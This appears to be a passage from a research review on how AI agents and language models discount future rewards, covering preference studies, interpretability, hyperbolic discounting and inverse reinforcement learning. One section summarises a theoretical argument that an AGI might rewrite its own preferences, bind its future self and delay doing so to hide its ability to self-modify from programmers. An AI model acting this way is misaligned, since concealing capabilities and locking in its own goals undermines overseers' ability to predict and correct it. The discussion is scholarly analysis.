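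Mazeika and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation of such order effects. A model that is indifferent but has to choose may always pick the same position, and they found that averaging over both orders made a model's other choices easier to predict. Indifference may explain some close decisions, but it works less well for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When the question set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, so a model that understood the deadline would not have been indifferent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the useless ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice almost always depended on which option came first.

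Most of the large commercial models handled these deadlines well. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models chose the payment that could arrive by the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models simply chose the short-term payment for any deadline under ten years. That rule gives the right answer here, but it would fail if the later payment arrived in three years and the deadline was in five.

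Users cannot always correct a model's patience by telling it what they want. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The models then chose between sums of about 20 cents at different dates, and the researchers converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted in the instructed direction by close to the largest possible amount. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, and Llama 3.1 8B answered identical questions inconsistently.

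The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling models that they were a person in Iran, Europe or the United States had no clear effect on any of the 12. These results differ from the finding by Fish and colleagues that changes to the prompt hardly affected patience, but their 36 variations changed only the user's name. Unlike an instruction to be future-oriented, a name gives a model no reason to change its answer. Most of the 12 models failed to respond even to that instruction.

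### Time preference inside a language model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its choices. Their main causal method was activation patching, which uses two prompts that lead to different answers. They copied one component's activity from the model's run on the first prompt into its run on the second. If the answer changed, that component contributed to the choice.

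This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. The attention component in layer 24, which moves information between words, had an especially large effect. A simple classifier could tell from the activity in layer 26 whether the preference was short-term or long-term, with 99% accuracy. The model also represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, even though the deadline often didn't affect its choices.

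The researchers then added a constant pattern of activity to the model while it answered. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern favoured short-term answers. The pattern also shifted open-ended writing from urgent problems towards longer-term strategy, but stronger versions made the text worse. Layers 19 to 22 worked best for changing the preference and layer 26 worked best for reading it, so the best layer for detecting a preference may not be the best one for changing it.

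These interventions show that activity in this part of the network affects the model's choices between dates, but they do not isolate a discount factor. Most of the patching experiments used prompts with deadlines, so some of the components may process deadlines rather than determine patience. In prompts without deadlines, the effect was weaker and came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22, but this result comes from only ten pairs of prompts. The same region also carries information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, which is unrelated to time preference.

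### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the range of answers each study allowed. Fish and colleagues considered interest rates from 0% to 20% a year, so the lowest yearly discount factor they could report was about 0.83. The highest value in the study by Mazyaki and colleagues was 0.95, which appears to refer to a choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. That is only about 0.51 over a year. If so, the two scales do not overlap, and the human average of 0.75 from the meta-analysis falls between them. A model with that discount factor would look as impatient as possible in the study by Fish and colleagues and as patient as possible in the study by Mazyaki and colleagues.

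More fundamentally, answers to questions about money can reflect the interest rate instead of γ. Suppose anyone can save or borrow at 5% a year, and someone can choose between $100 now and $120 in a year. Even a very impatient person should choose the $120, because they can borrow $114 against it and spend that today. Patient and impatient people should both choose the later payment whenever it is more than $105, so their choices don't show how patient they are. Expected inflation also affects the choice, since it reduces what the later sum will buy.

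People's choices in experiments often imply discount rates far above any bank's interest rate, so people evidently do not compare the options with market rates, or cannot borrow so easily. But language models are trained on a lot of financial advice, and a market rate is appropriate when a model chooses for a user, as in the test by Fish and colleagues. A low fitted rate may therefore reflect knowledge of finance more than patience. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that no single discount rate is rational for money, since the right rate depends on economic conditions such as interest rates.

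The shift from impatient to patient models between 2024 and 2026 is ambiguous in the same way, because the questions and the human samples changed along with the models. Newer models may discount later rewards less, or they may just be better at recognizing a good investment.

### Stated patience and behaviour in long tasks

A language model's answers about money may not match the discount factor that best describes its behaviour as an agent, because training can shape the two separately. For example, a model may learn from financial texts to wait for $105 rather than take a smaller sum now, but learn from rewards for quick results to neglect problems that appear late in a project.

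None of these studies tests whether models that give patient answers also act patiently in long tasks. Ross and colleagues say their method assumes models would do what they say, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many steps to future work. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that the largest models' answers to open-ended questions matched their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This shows some consistency between stated preferences and free choices, but the questions asked for single answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, and did not test patience over many steps.

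A more direct test could use the renewable stock from the earlier example. An agent would manage a series of simulated stocks with different yields, with its final score as the only reward and no way to borrow or reinvest. If it sells every stock that yields less than 5% of its sale price per step and keeps the rest, it behaves as if its γ_A were about 0.95. Researchers could compare this figure with the one from the same model's answers about money. The task would have to run long enough for the harvests to matter, and the agent would have to understand the yields, because a mistaken forecast could look like impatience.

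## When the human's own discounting is inconsistent or mistaken

A person who discounts hyperbolically has no single γ_H. If they weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1+kt), their discount factor for one further step of delay starts at 1/(1+k) and rises towards 1. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) work this out for k = 1 in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. Moving a reward from now to the next step halves its value, but moving it from step 9 to step 10 reduces its value by only 1/11. An agent with a γ_A of 0.8 would be more patient than this person about the first delay and less patient about the second, and no constant γ_A would match both.

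### The plan and the day

Suppose a person with k = 0.1 per day can spend day 30 on a tiring job that brings a reward ten days later. Without discounting, the effort counts as 10 and the reward as 16. Today, the effort counts as 10/4 = 2.5 and the reward as 16/5 = 3.2, so the person plans to do the job. On day 30, the effort counts in full and the reward as 16/2 = 8, so the person would rather skip it. The preference flips when the job is a little under seven days away.

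An AI agent keeps this person's calendar and can hold the booking or cancel it. It holds the booking if it follows the person's plan, but cancels on day 24 if it checks the person's current preference every day and acts on that. An agent with a constant discount factor holds the booking if γ_A is above (10/16)^(1/10), or about 0.954, so its choice depends on how its designer averaged the person's discounting. Over 40 days, the weight the person gives a reward falls to 1/5, equivalent to a constant factor of 0.961 per day, and an agent using that factor holds the booking. Over the first 10 days, the weight falls to 1/2, equivalent to 0.933 per day, and an agent using that factor cancels.

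| Agent | What it does | Value to the person today | Value to the person on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the plan | Holds the booking | 0.7 | −2 |
| Obeys the moment | Cancels | 0 | 0 |
| Averages over 40 days (γ_A = 0.961) | Holds the booking | 0.7 | −2 |
| Averages over 10 days (γ_A = 0.933) | Cancels | 0 | 0 |

The averaging agent never reverses its choice, but it doesn't settle the conflict between the person's plan and their preference in the moment. It follows the plan if it averages over 29 days or more and the momentary preference if the period is shorter, and nothing in the person's preferences determines which period is right.

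Following a person's preferences at each moment can also produce a result they never wanted. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 one step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising and get nothing for having joined.

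Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to act on such preferences. A resolute agent keeps to its initial plan, so it joins and exercises, for a value of 1. A naive agent replans at each step without expecting to change its plan, so it pays the fee and never exercises, for a value of −1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't join, for a value of 0. All three behave identically under exponential discounting. An agent with a constant γ_A never wastes the fee here, since it joins and exercises if γ_A is above about 0.59 and otherwise stays away.

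The resolute agent has to track time as well as the task, because the weights it applies depend on how long ago the person made the plan. Skalse and Abate show that in some tasks no resolute policy can choose its actions from the current state alone.

### Which preference is the real one

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines a person with two kinds of reward, one long-term and one short-term. At every turn the person values the future as the sum of

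γ_l^τ × (long-term reward) + γ_s^τ × (short-term reward)

over all delays τ, where γ_s is lower than γ_l. Each part is exponential, but the sum is inconsistent because the person starts the weights afresh at each turn.

Suppose a person discounts long-term health by γ_l = 0.99 per step and short-term pleasure by γ_s = 0.8, and a rich dessert gives 10 units of pleasure and does 5 units of harm to long-term health. Ten steps ahead, the pleasure counts as 1.1 and the harm as 4.5, so the person plans to refuse the dessert. When it is served, the pleasure counts as 10 and the harm as 5, so the person eats it. Armstrong considers three ways to make such a person consistent and thinks none of them is ideal.

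An agent could freeze the weights as they stand today, but the short-term weight shrinks so fast that after twenty steps it is only 1.4% of the long-term one. The agent would then refuse a dessert that gave 10 units of pleasure and reduced health by 0.2 units. Armstrong points out that freezing the weights almost destroys one of the person's sources of reward.

The agent could instead give both kinds of reward the same discount factor. The short-term kind would then matter far more in long-range plans than it ever did to the person. In the dessert example, a reward of 10 outweighs a reward of 5 at every distance, so the agent would schedule desserts months ahead.

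Armstrong's third option starts from how the person lives and looks for a consistent reward function that would produce roughly the same mix of behaviour with less waste. How much dessert the person would still eat depends on how they see it. Someone who thinks of it as a sin may want none, while someone who thinks of it as a harmless quirk may want as much as before. This option seems closest to what most people would accept, but the two reward functions and the two discount factors don't contain the person's view of themselves, so the agent would have to ask about it or infer it from behaviour.

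In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defends freezing as correct by definition, because someone who designs an agent to serve their present preferences will rate an agent that keeps those preferences above one that drops them. That explains what a person would choose when delegating, but it gives the decision to whichever self is delegating. Freezing keeps the booking if the person with the calendar hands it over today, but cancels it if they hand it over on day 30.

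### Impatience as a forecasting error

A person may also look impatient without being so. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models people who care equally about every date but see distant rewards less clearly.

A person who thinks about a reward t days away gets a noisy impression of its value, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t. Knowing this, the person shifts the impression towards what such rewards are usually worth. If the usual value is zero, the resulting estimate is, on average, the true value multiplied by

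1/(1+αt),

where α is the variance of the noise for one day's delay divided by the variance of the true values. This is the hyperbolic weight, with α in place of k.

Suppose the person with the calendar is of this kind, with α = 0.1. On day 30 they estimate the reward of 16 at 8, on average, and want to cancel, although by their own preferences 16 in ten days is well worth 10 of effort now. A second person with the same preferences and half the noise variance has an α of 0.05. They estimate the reward at 16/1.5 = 10.7, on average, and go ahead. An observer would call the second person more patient, but the two are equally patient and the second forecasts more accurately. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who mistook these people for ordinary discounters would estimate exactly this curve as their discount function.

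An AI agent that copied the first person's apparent discounting would copy the error, and could cancel even if it knew that the reward was 16. Gabaix and Laibson compare this to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Steering round it lowers the driver's utility by 2 and hitting it lowers it by 4. But most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, so the average driver expects hitting it to lower utility by only 1.3, and drives on. The driver cares about an impact a few seconds away but underestimates it, so a car with better sensors should steer round the pothole.

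On this account the true γ_H is 1, and the person and the agent are equally patient but know different things about the rewards. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting has no "normative import", meaning it doesn't indicate what is good for the person. They also accept that people have genuine time preferences, so an agent that treated all impatience as error would be wrong about some of it.

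They cite several findings that fit their account. Monkeys discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to choose more patiently, as do people who have to think for an hour before deciding. Better self-control could explain some of the results in people, but it hardly explains why the same monkeys were patient in only one of the tasks.

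Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested a related idea by removing the delay. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments described as a series of reductions, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time. The immediate payments have a correct value, which is $30.64 in this example. People undervalued them after a few reductions and overvalued them after many. Their apparent impatience fell as the number of reductions rose, and the fall was 86% as strong as with real delays.

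In a further experiment, people said how sure they were of each choice and answered some questions twice. Impatience fell with delay only a tenth as strongly in the confident, consistent choices as in the rest. Enke and colleagues infer that valuation errors cause at least 90% of the hyperbolic pattern. This estimate assumes that the two groups of choices differ only in how many errors they contain, which the experiment could not guarantee. It also applies only to the shape of the discount curve. Someone who made no errors could still discount at a steady rate, and these experiments don't show that such a rate is a mistake.

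An agent needs a way to tell an error from a temptation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests offering people a choice between committing themselves and staying flexible. People who expect to give in to temptation will want to bind themselves, for instance by telling the agent today to ignore any later cancellation. People who discount because the future is uncertain will want to keep their options open. Gabaix and Laibson's forecasters would not want to commit either, since they will see the reward more clearly later. But a naive hyperbolic discounter also sees no need to commit, so a refusal fits both explanations and only a request for commitment is informative.

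### The case for respecting impatience

If someone foresees a later reward perfectly and still prefers a smaller one now, they have made no forecasting error for an agent to correct. The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki argues in *Time-biases and Rationality* that it is very difficult to say which requirement of rationality such a person breaks. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) write in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that economists call people rational if their preferences are complete and transitive and they act on them. They say that someone whose preferences are inconsistent over time can meet this standard at every moment while disagreeing with their past self, just as two people can disagree without either being irrational.

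In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) argues against the common social-science view that a rational person may discount the future, but only exponentially. He reconstructs the best argument for this view, finds that argument deeply flawed, and holds that other forms of discounting are often rational. On his view, an agent would need a better reason than simplicity to replace a person's hyperbolic curve with a constant γ.

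A reply, *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts only that if it is permissible to favour the near future at all, it is permissible to do so inconsistently. Someone can accept that and still conclude that neither is permissible. The reply defends time neutralists, who hold that a benefit's date alone is an arbitrary reason to care less about it. An agent designed on their principles would set γ_A to 1 for everyone, except to account for any risk that the reward never arrives.

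One defence of discounting appeals to personal identity. People change, so less of today's person may be around to enjoy a reward in thirty years. *Rationality and Future Discounting* considers this the best justification available, but argues that the standard version can support only a form of discounting that others can exploit. A gym could exploit a naive person who never exercises by collecting a fee of 1 every month, and the person would be better off at every date if they had never joined. An agent that respects impatience can still refuse to pay that fee, since a sophisticated version of the same person would refuse too. It is harder to say whether the agent should also make the person exercise.

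A similar question arises in law for human advisers. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has a legal duty of loyalty and care to someone who relies on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI systems and describe two readings of loyalty. The fiduciary follows instructions under the obedience model and uses its own judgment on the person's behalf under the best-interests model. They prefer the best-interests model for AI, partly because no one can give complete instructions to a complex system and partly because the system's design can manipulate the instructions people give.

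They suggest that a fiduciary that gives advice could usefully correct inconsistent time preferences. Such an AI might learn a person's reward function at one discount factor, then use a higher one to make recommendations from the same rewards. This would be a deliberate discount mismatch, like the one an investment adviser introduces when urging a client to think about retirement. It is much easier to defend as advice than as control, because the client can ignore a recommendation, while the agent with the calendar would hold the booking.

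Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their choices between earlier and later rewards were much more likely to follow an expert's advice. If these people are also the ones making valuation errors, an adviser would mostly change mistaken choices and leave settled preferences alone.

An AI agent that follows a person's momentary preferences could even breach a fiduciary duty to them. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive service in court by arguing that engagement shows what users want. A court that considered research on addiction and well-being might find the company negligent. But Benthall and Shekman stress that the law on AI fiduciaries is unsettled. A court that rejected engagement as a measure of users' interests would also not have decided which discount factor to use for them.

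### Nudging a person towards a distant goal

An AI that advises or reminds people has to predict when they need help. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a person who discounts hyperbolically. Its example is a health app that encourages daily physical therapy by reminding the user that the therapy will let them return to a favourite sport.

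In the model, the person moves through a network of states towards either a goal worth 1 or a nearer distraction worth less, such as watching television. At each step the AI can nudge the person, which lowers their k for that step. The AI plans with a discount factor of 0.99. It needs a model of the person to decide when to nudge, but planning with a hyperbolic model takes a lot of computation, so Moore and colleagues looked for a constant γ that could replace the person's hyperbolic discount function.

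If this γ is too high, the AI expects the person to reach the goal unaided and misses a nudge they needed. If it is too low, the AI nudges people who would have reached the goal anyway. Moore and colleagues treat missed nudges as the worse error, because a needless nudge is only an annoyance. They compare two constants:

γ_mhr = exp(−k) and γ_safe = 1/(1+k).

"mhr" stands for mean hazard rate. If the hyperbola comes from uncertainty about a hazard rate, k is the average rate, and γ_mhr is the discount factor for someone who is certain that the rate is k. The new constant, γ_safe, is the factor that the hyperbolic person applies to the first step of delay. They discount every later step less, so a model that uses γ_safe for every step never overstates how attractive they find the goal compared with a nearer distraction.

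Suppose k = 1, the distraction is available immediately, and the goal is available two steps later. The person gives the goal a weight of 1/3, so they need a nudge only if the distraction is worth more than a third as much as the goal.

| The AI's model of the person | Weight on the goal | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True hyperbola | 0.333 | None |
| γ_safe = 0.5 | 0.25 | Needless nudges if the distraction is worth 0.25 to 0.333 |
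| γ_mhr = 0.368 | 0.135 | Needless nudges if it is worth 0.135 to 0.333 |
| γ = 0.7 | 0.49 | Missed nudges if it is worth 0.333 to 0.49 |

In this case any γ up to 0.577 would be safe, and the highest safe value gives the fewest needless nudges. But the AI can find that value only if it knows how far away the goal and the distraction are. To compute γ_safe, it needs only k, which it could estimate with a questionnaire such as Kirby's. γ_mhr is always more intrusive than γ_safe, because exp(−k) is below 1/(1+k) for every positive k.

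Moore and colleagues prove that an AI using either constant gives every nudge that an AI with the true hyperbolic model would give. The proof assumes that the result of every action is certain, that the person receives no negative reward along the way, and that they always take the action they value most. The AI must also assume that a nudge makes the person completely patient. Otherwise it might predict that the person was heading for the distraction but not nudge them because it expected the nudge to fail.

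The simulations relaxed these assumptions. They covered 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states, each run five times, and included simulated people with k between 0.1 and 5. These people received a penalty at each step, behaved slightly randomly and differed in how strongly they responded to nudges. The AI had to learn the transition probabilities as it went.

Both constants earned the AI more reward than a hyperbolic model set to the person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but its few mistakes caused the AI to miss more of the nudges that mattered. With the true transition probabilities, the AI using the hyperbolic model did as well as one with full information, so the weakness came from combining a sensitive model with poor early estimates, and more computation did not fix it.

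Of the two constants, γ_safe did better overall, and its advantage grew with the person's impatience. For patient people, γ_mhr did slightly better. Adding 0.2 to γ_safe caused more missed nudges. Nudging at every step missed none, but it earned little reward. In the tests of needless nudging, its error rate was 0.8, compared with 0.075 for γ_mhr. An AI that learned γ from the person's behaviour did worse than one that kept γ_safe, especially in the early rounds and when the goal was close. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from γ_safe and adjusting it as data comes in.

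These results support using a crude model of a person rather than an accurate one while the AI is still learning the task. They provide less evidence about which of a person's selves the AI should serve. The goal has the highest reward by construction, and the AI's own reward counts reaching it as success, so the designers have already chosen to favor the long term. The simulated people also never make a plan and then abandon it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they left out preference reversals, and that an AI that models a person's discounting as exponential may be unable to plan interventions that help people commit in advance.

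An AI could also change the task instead of the person's patience. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how removing distractions or adding shortcuts can help someone who overvalues the present get through a sequence of tasks. In the calendar example, the agent might split the tiring job into short sessions so that no single day requires 10 units of effort.

### When the agent is the inconsistent party

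The agent's discounting can also be inconsistent. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, that discounts a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, it values a reward of 16 on Tuesday at 8 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16 instead.

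A person can do little about such a reversal except make commitments, but an AGI might rewrite its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy propose the weight 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. If the AGI makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday it compares 16/2 = 8 with 30/3 = 10 and waits as planned. This freezes the weights, as in Armstrong's model, but here the agent freezes its own. The AGI could also bind its future self in other ways, even making it less intelligent or less well informed so that following the old plan would be its safest choice.

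A human who relies on the agent then couldn't reliably predict its behavior on Tuesday from a test on Monday. An agent that fixed the problem itself would also lock in Monday's preferences, whether or not they matched the human's. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an AGI might delay the change to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. They advise programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to choose consistent ones.

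Their argument is purely theoretical, and one step is weak. They say that preferences that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most possible discount functions are. But the number of possible functions of each kind is little evidence of which ones training produces, and the standard methods train agents with a constant γ. The hyperbolic pattern in GPT-4o's answers about money is a better reason to take the possibility seriously.

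## Inferring what the human wants under a wrong discount factor

In the examples so far, the agent knew the reward function. Often nobody can write one down, so the agent has to work out what the human wants by watching what they do. The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour under an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. That assumption includes a discount factor. If the agent assumes the human shares its own discount factor, γ_A, when the human's is actually γ_H, it can mistake patience or impatience for a like or dislike of something.

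Suppose again that someone owns a renewable stock, this time with a discount factor of 0.9. Selling is worth 100 and each harvest is worth 5, so keeping the stock for one more step and then selling it is worth 0.9 × (5 + 100) = 94.5. The owner usually sells but sometimes keeps the stock. Many IRL methods describe such behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, meaning the chance of each action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 0.2, the difference of 5.5 between the two values gives odds of e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, in favour of selling.

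Suppose a learner knows β and the value of the sale but not h, the value of a harvest. It infers from the odds that keeping the stock for another step is worth 94.5 to the owner, so it solves γ_A × (h + 100) = 94.5 for h.

| Discount factor the learner assumes | Inferred value of a harvest |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 6.2 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 5.0 |
| 0.91 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | −4.5 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the owner dislikes harvests, because it cannot otherwise explain why such a patient person would sell. If it then managed a stock that nobody could sell, it would leave the crop in the ground. If the owner instead had a discount factor of 0.99 and never sold, a learner that assumed 0.9 could make the opposite mistake, because it would conclude that each harvest was worth more than 11.

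Every row of the table predicts the same odds of 3 to 1, so more data from this task would not reveal the error. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for people who always act optimally. For any reward function and any two discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies under the second discount factor as the original has under the first. The second reward for a state is the state's optimal value under the original reward and discount factor, minus the second discount factor times the highest expected value of the next state, also measured under the original reward and discount factor. A perfect fit to one person's policy is therefore no evidence that the learner has assumed the right discount factor.

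If the agent only has to copy the human in the same task, the wrong reward and the wrong discount factor cancel out. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this use, imitation learning, from preference elicitation, which aims to find out what the human wants. The errors can stop cancelling when the task changes, or when someone corrects the agent's discount factor but keeps the reward it learned.

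### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are best. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Engineers use it to guide an agent during training.

The change adds γΦ to the agent's reward when it enters a state and subtracts Φ when it leaves one step later. Seen from the moment of entry, the subtraction is discounted to γΦ, so the two amounts cancel. Over an endless task, only −Φ for the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.

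A loan on these terms is neutral only for someone with that exact discount factor. If the learner assumes γ_A, it cannot tell the true reward from one with γ_AΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added. But for a human with γ_H,

γ_AΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ_HΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_A − γ_H)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is potential shaping at γ_H, which doesn't change the optimal policy. The last term acts as an additional reward or penalty for reaching s′. If Φ is large enough, this term outweighs the true reward.

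Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states. From the first state, a person can go straight to the last one or pass through the middle one. Suppose going straight gives a reward of 1, the detour gives nothing, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's is γ_H = 0.94. The person's behaviour then fits both the true reward and one that also adds 950 for entering the middle state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. At 0.95, these changes add 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0 to the value of the detour. At 0.94, they add 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10, so an agent that used the altered reward with the person's discount factor would take the detour.

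In this example, any potential above 100 reverses the choice. If the learner had assumed a discount factor of 0.941, the potential would have to be above 1,000. The person's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be, so any gap between the discount factors, however small, can cause the problem.

### Why a small error is not safe

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a learner must have the right γ to guarantee that the reward function it infers has exactly the right optimal policies. They presumed that a slightly wrong γ would give similar policies, and left the question to later work.

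Their 2024 paper shows that there is no such guarantee. Its Theorem 4 applies to any model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. If the learner's discount factor differs from the human's at all, the distance between the learned reward and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, has no guaranteed upper bound below 0.5. This holds in every task with at least one state where the choice of action affects the next state, and for any discount factor used to compare the two rewards.

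The STARC distance measures how differently two reward functions rank policies. It first removes differences that never affect the ranking, such as potential shaping at the discount factor used for the comparison. It then treats both reward functions as vectors, scales them to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

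A distance of 0.5 is large because it is also the distance from any reward function to one under which all policies are equally good. By this measure, a learner could do as well without observing the human. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, however, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so the error is slightly less extreme than they suggest.

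The figure of 0.5 follows from potential shaping. Adding a huge potential to one copy of a learned reward and subtracting it from another produces two rewards that both fit the human's behaviour at γ_A. But at γ_H the potential leaves residues that point in opposite directions, so the distance between the two rewards is close to 1. The true reward must then be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them, and the learner has no evidence for choosing between them.

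Unlike an error in the discount factor, an error in β leaves the ranking of policies correct. The learner misestimates how reliably the person chooses, but this only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

### How much the theorem implies in practice

The theorem describes the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost all others. Few people have a reward function with a bonus of 950 followed by a penalty of 1,000, and few learning methods would choose one when a simpler reward fits. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards, the guarantee only has to hold among simple rewards.

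Their test is also very strict. They prove that, by the same measure, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can tolerate even slight errors in the observed policy. Every learner that works from a limited sample makes such errors, even with the right γ, so failing the test doesn't show that a wrong discount factor is worse than ordinary sampling error. A large STARC distance means that the learned reward ranks some pair of policies badly wrong, but the best policy under that reward may still be the right one.

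Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives the example of a person who gets a reward from only one transition, such as reaching a goal, and says that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are best. This is true if the result of every action is certain, because the best plan is always to reach the goal as soon as possible, but it can fail when chance is involved. For example, the language model choosing between a short method and a more reliable long one had only one kind of reward, and its best choice still depended on γ.

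But the stock example shows that a wrong γ can also distort an ordinary reward function. Only the value of a harvest was unknown, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changed the estimate of that value by more than 1. The error in an inferred reward is roughly the gap between the discount factors times the value of the next state, so it grows with the effective horizon. If γ_H = 0.99 and a person gets a reward of 1 at every step, the next state is worth about 100, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can shift an inferred reward by about 1, as much as the reward itself.

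In such ordinary cases, a smaller gap does lead to a smaller error, and the limited experimental evidence fits this. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Chan and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate assumptions reduce them. Those experiments covered many kinds of wrong assumption, not just a wrong discount factor.

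### When the human does not discount exponentially

A learner that assumes any constant γ will misread a person whose preferences reverse over time. In the gym example, a naive person joined for a fee, planning to exercise, and then went home. No one with a constant γ would do this, so the learner must infer that the person likes paying for a membership, or at least doesn't mind, and it might sign them up for another. It would also infer that exercise isn't worth the effort to them, mistaking a temptation they would have liked to resist for a settled preference.

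One remedy is to include the person's inconsistent discounting in the model of their behaviour, as Evans and colleagues (2016) did for people whose discounting is approximately hyperbolic. But knowing how a person discounts does not remove all the ambiguity about what they want.

In the paper with the gym example, Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the person's discount function exactly but plans with a different one, using the learned reward. They consider tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, and people who are Boltzmann-rational versions of the resolute, naive or sophisticated type. In nearly all such tasks, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the person's discount function but different behaviour under the one used for planning. The learner could not determine which of the two is right, even with unlimited data.

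This result requires the two discount functions to give different weights to the first step of delay. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, it covers every constant discount factor except 0.5. Moore and colleagues recommend this same value as γ_safe for predicting such a person. Skalse and Abate prove separately that 0.5 also fails in some tasks, because the two discount functions differ at longer delays.

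The ambiguity is a problem for Benthall and Shekman's suggestion that an AI adviser could learn a person's rewards at one discount factor and make recommendations at a higher one. Two people who behave identically might need different advice, and the adviser could not tell from their behaviour alone which advice each one needs.

Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the learner assumes the wrong non-exponential discount function. The gym example suggests the errors can be serious.

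### Learning from people with different horizons

A learner could try to infer the discount factor along with the reward. Giwa and Lee (2021) adapted a standard IRL method to do this, after observing that the learned reward varies with the assumed discount factor. But if the learner allows every reward function, one person's policy in one task cannot determine both, because Turner and colleagues' construction gives a reward that matches the policy at any γ. The learner must either restrict the rewards it considers or use more varied data.

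Yao and colleagues use data from several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor for one expert can adjust the reward to fit that expert's behavior, but the same reward must also fit the other experts' behavior. In their analysis of experts who act slightly randomly, each expert adds one equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown per state, the state's value to that expert. The reward adds one more unknown per state, shared by all the experts. With enough experts, the equations usually have no solution if the discount factors are wrong.

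They tested the idea in three small simulated tasks. In the "toy" task, an expert can go straight to a reward of 10, or first stop to collect 6 or 7. Each attempt to move succeeds 95% of the time on the direct route, 90% for the stop worth 6, and 60% for the stop worth 7. If an attempt fails, the expert stays put and tries again. Going straight is best if γ is below about 0.43, the stop worth 6 is best up to about 0.88, and the stop worth 7 is best above that.

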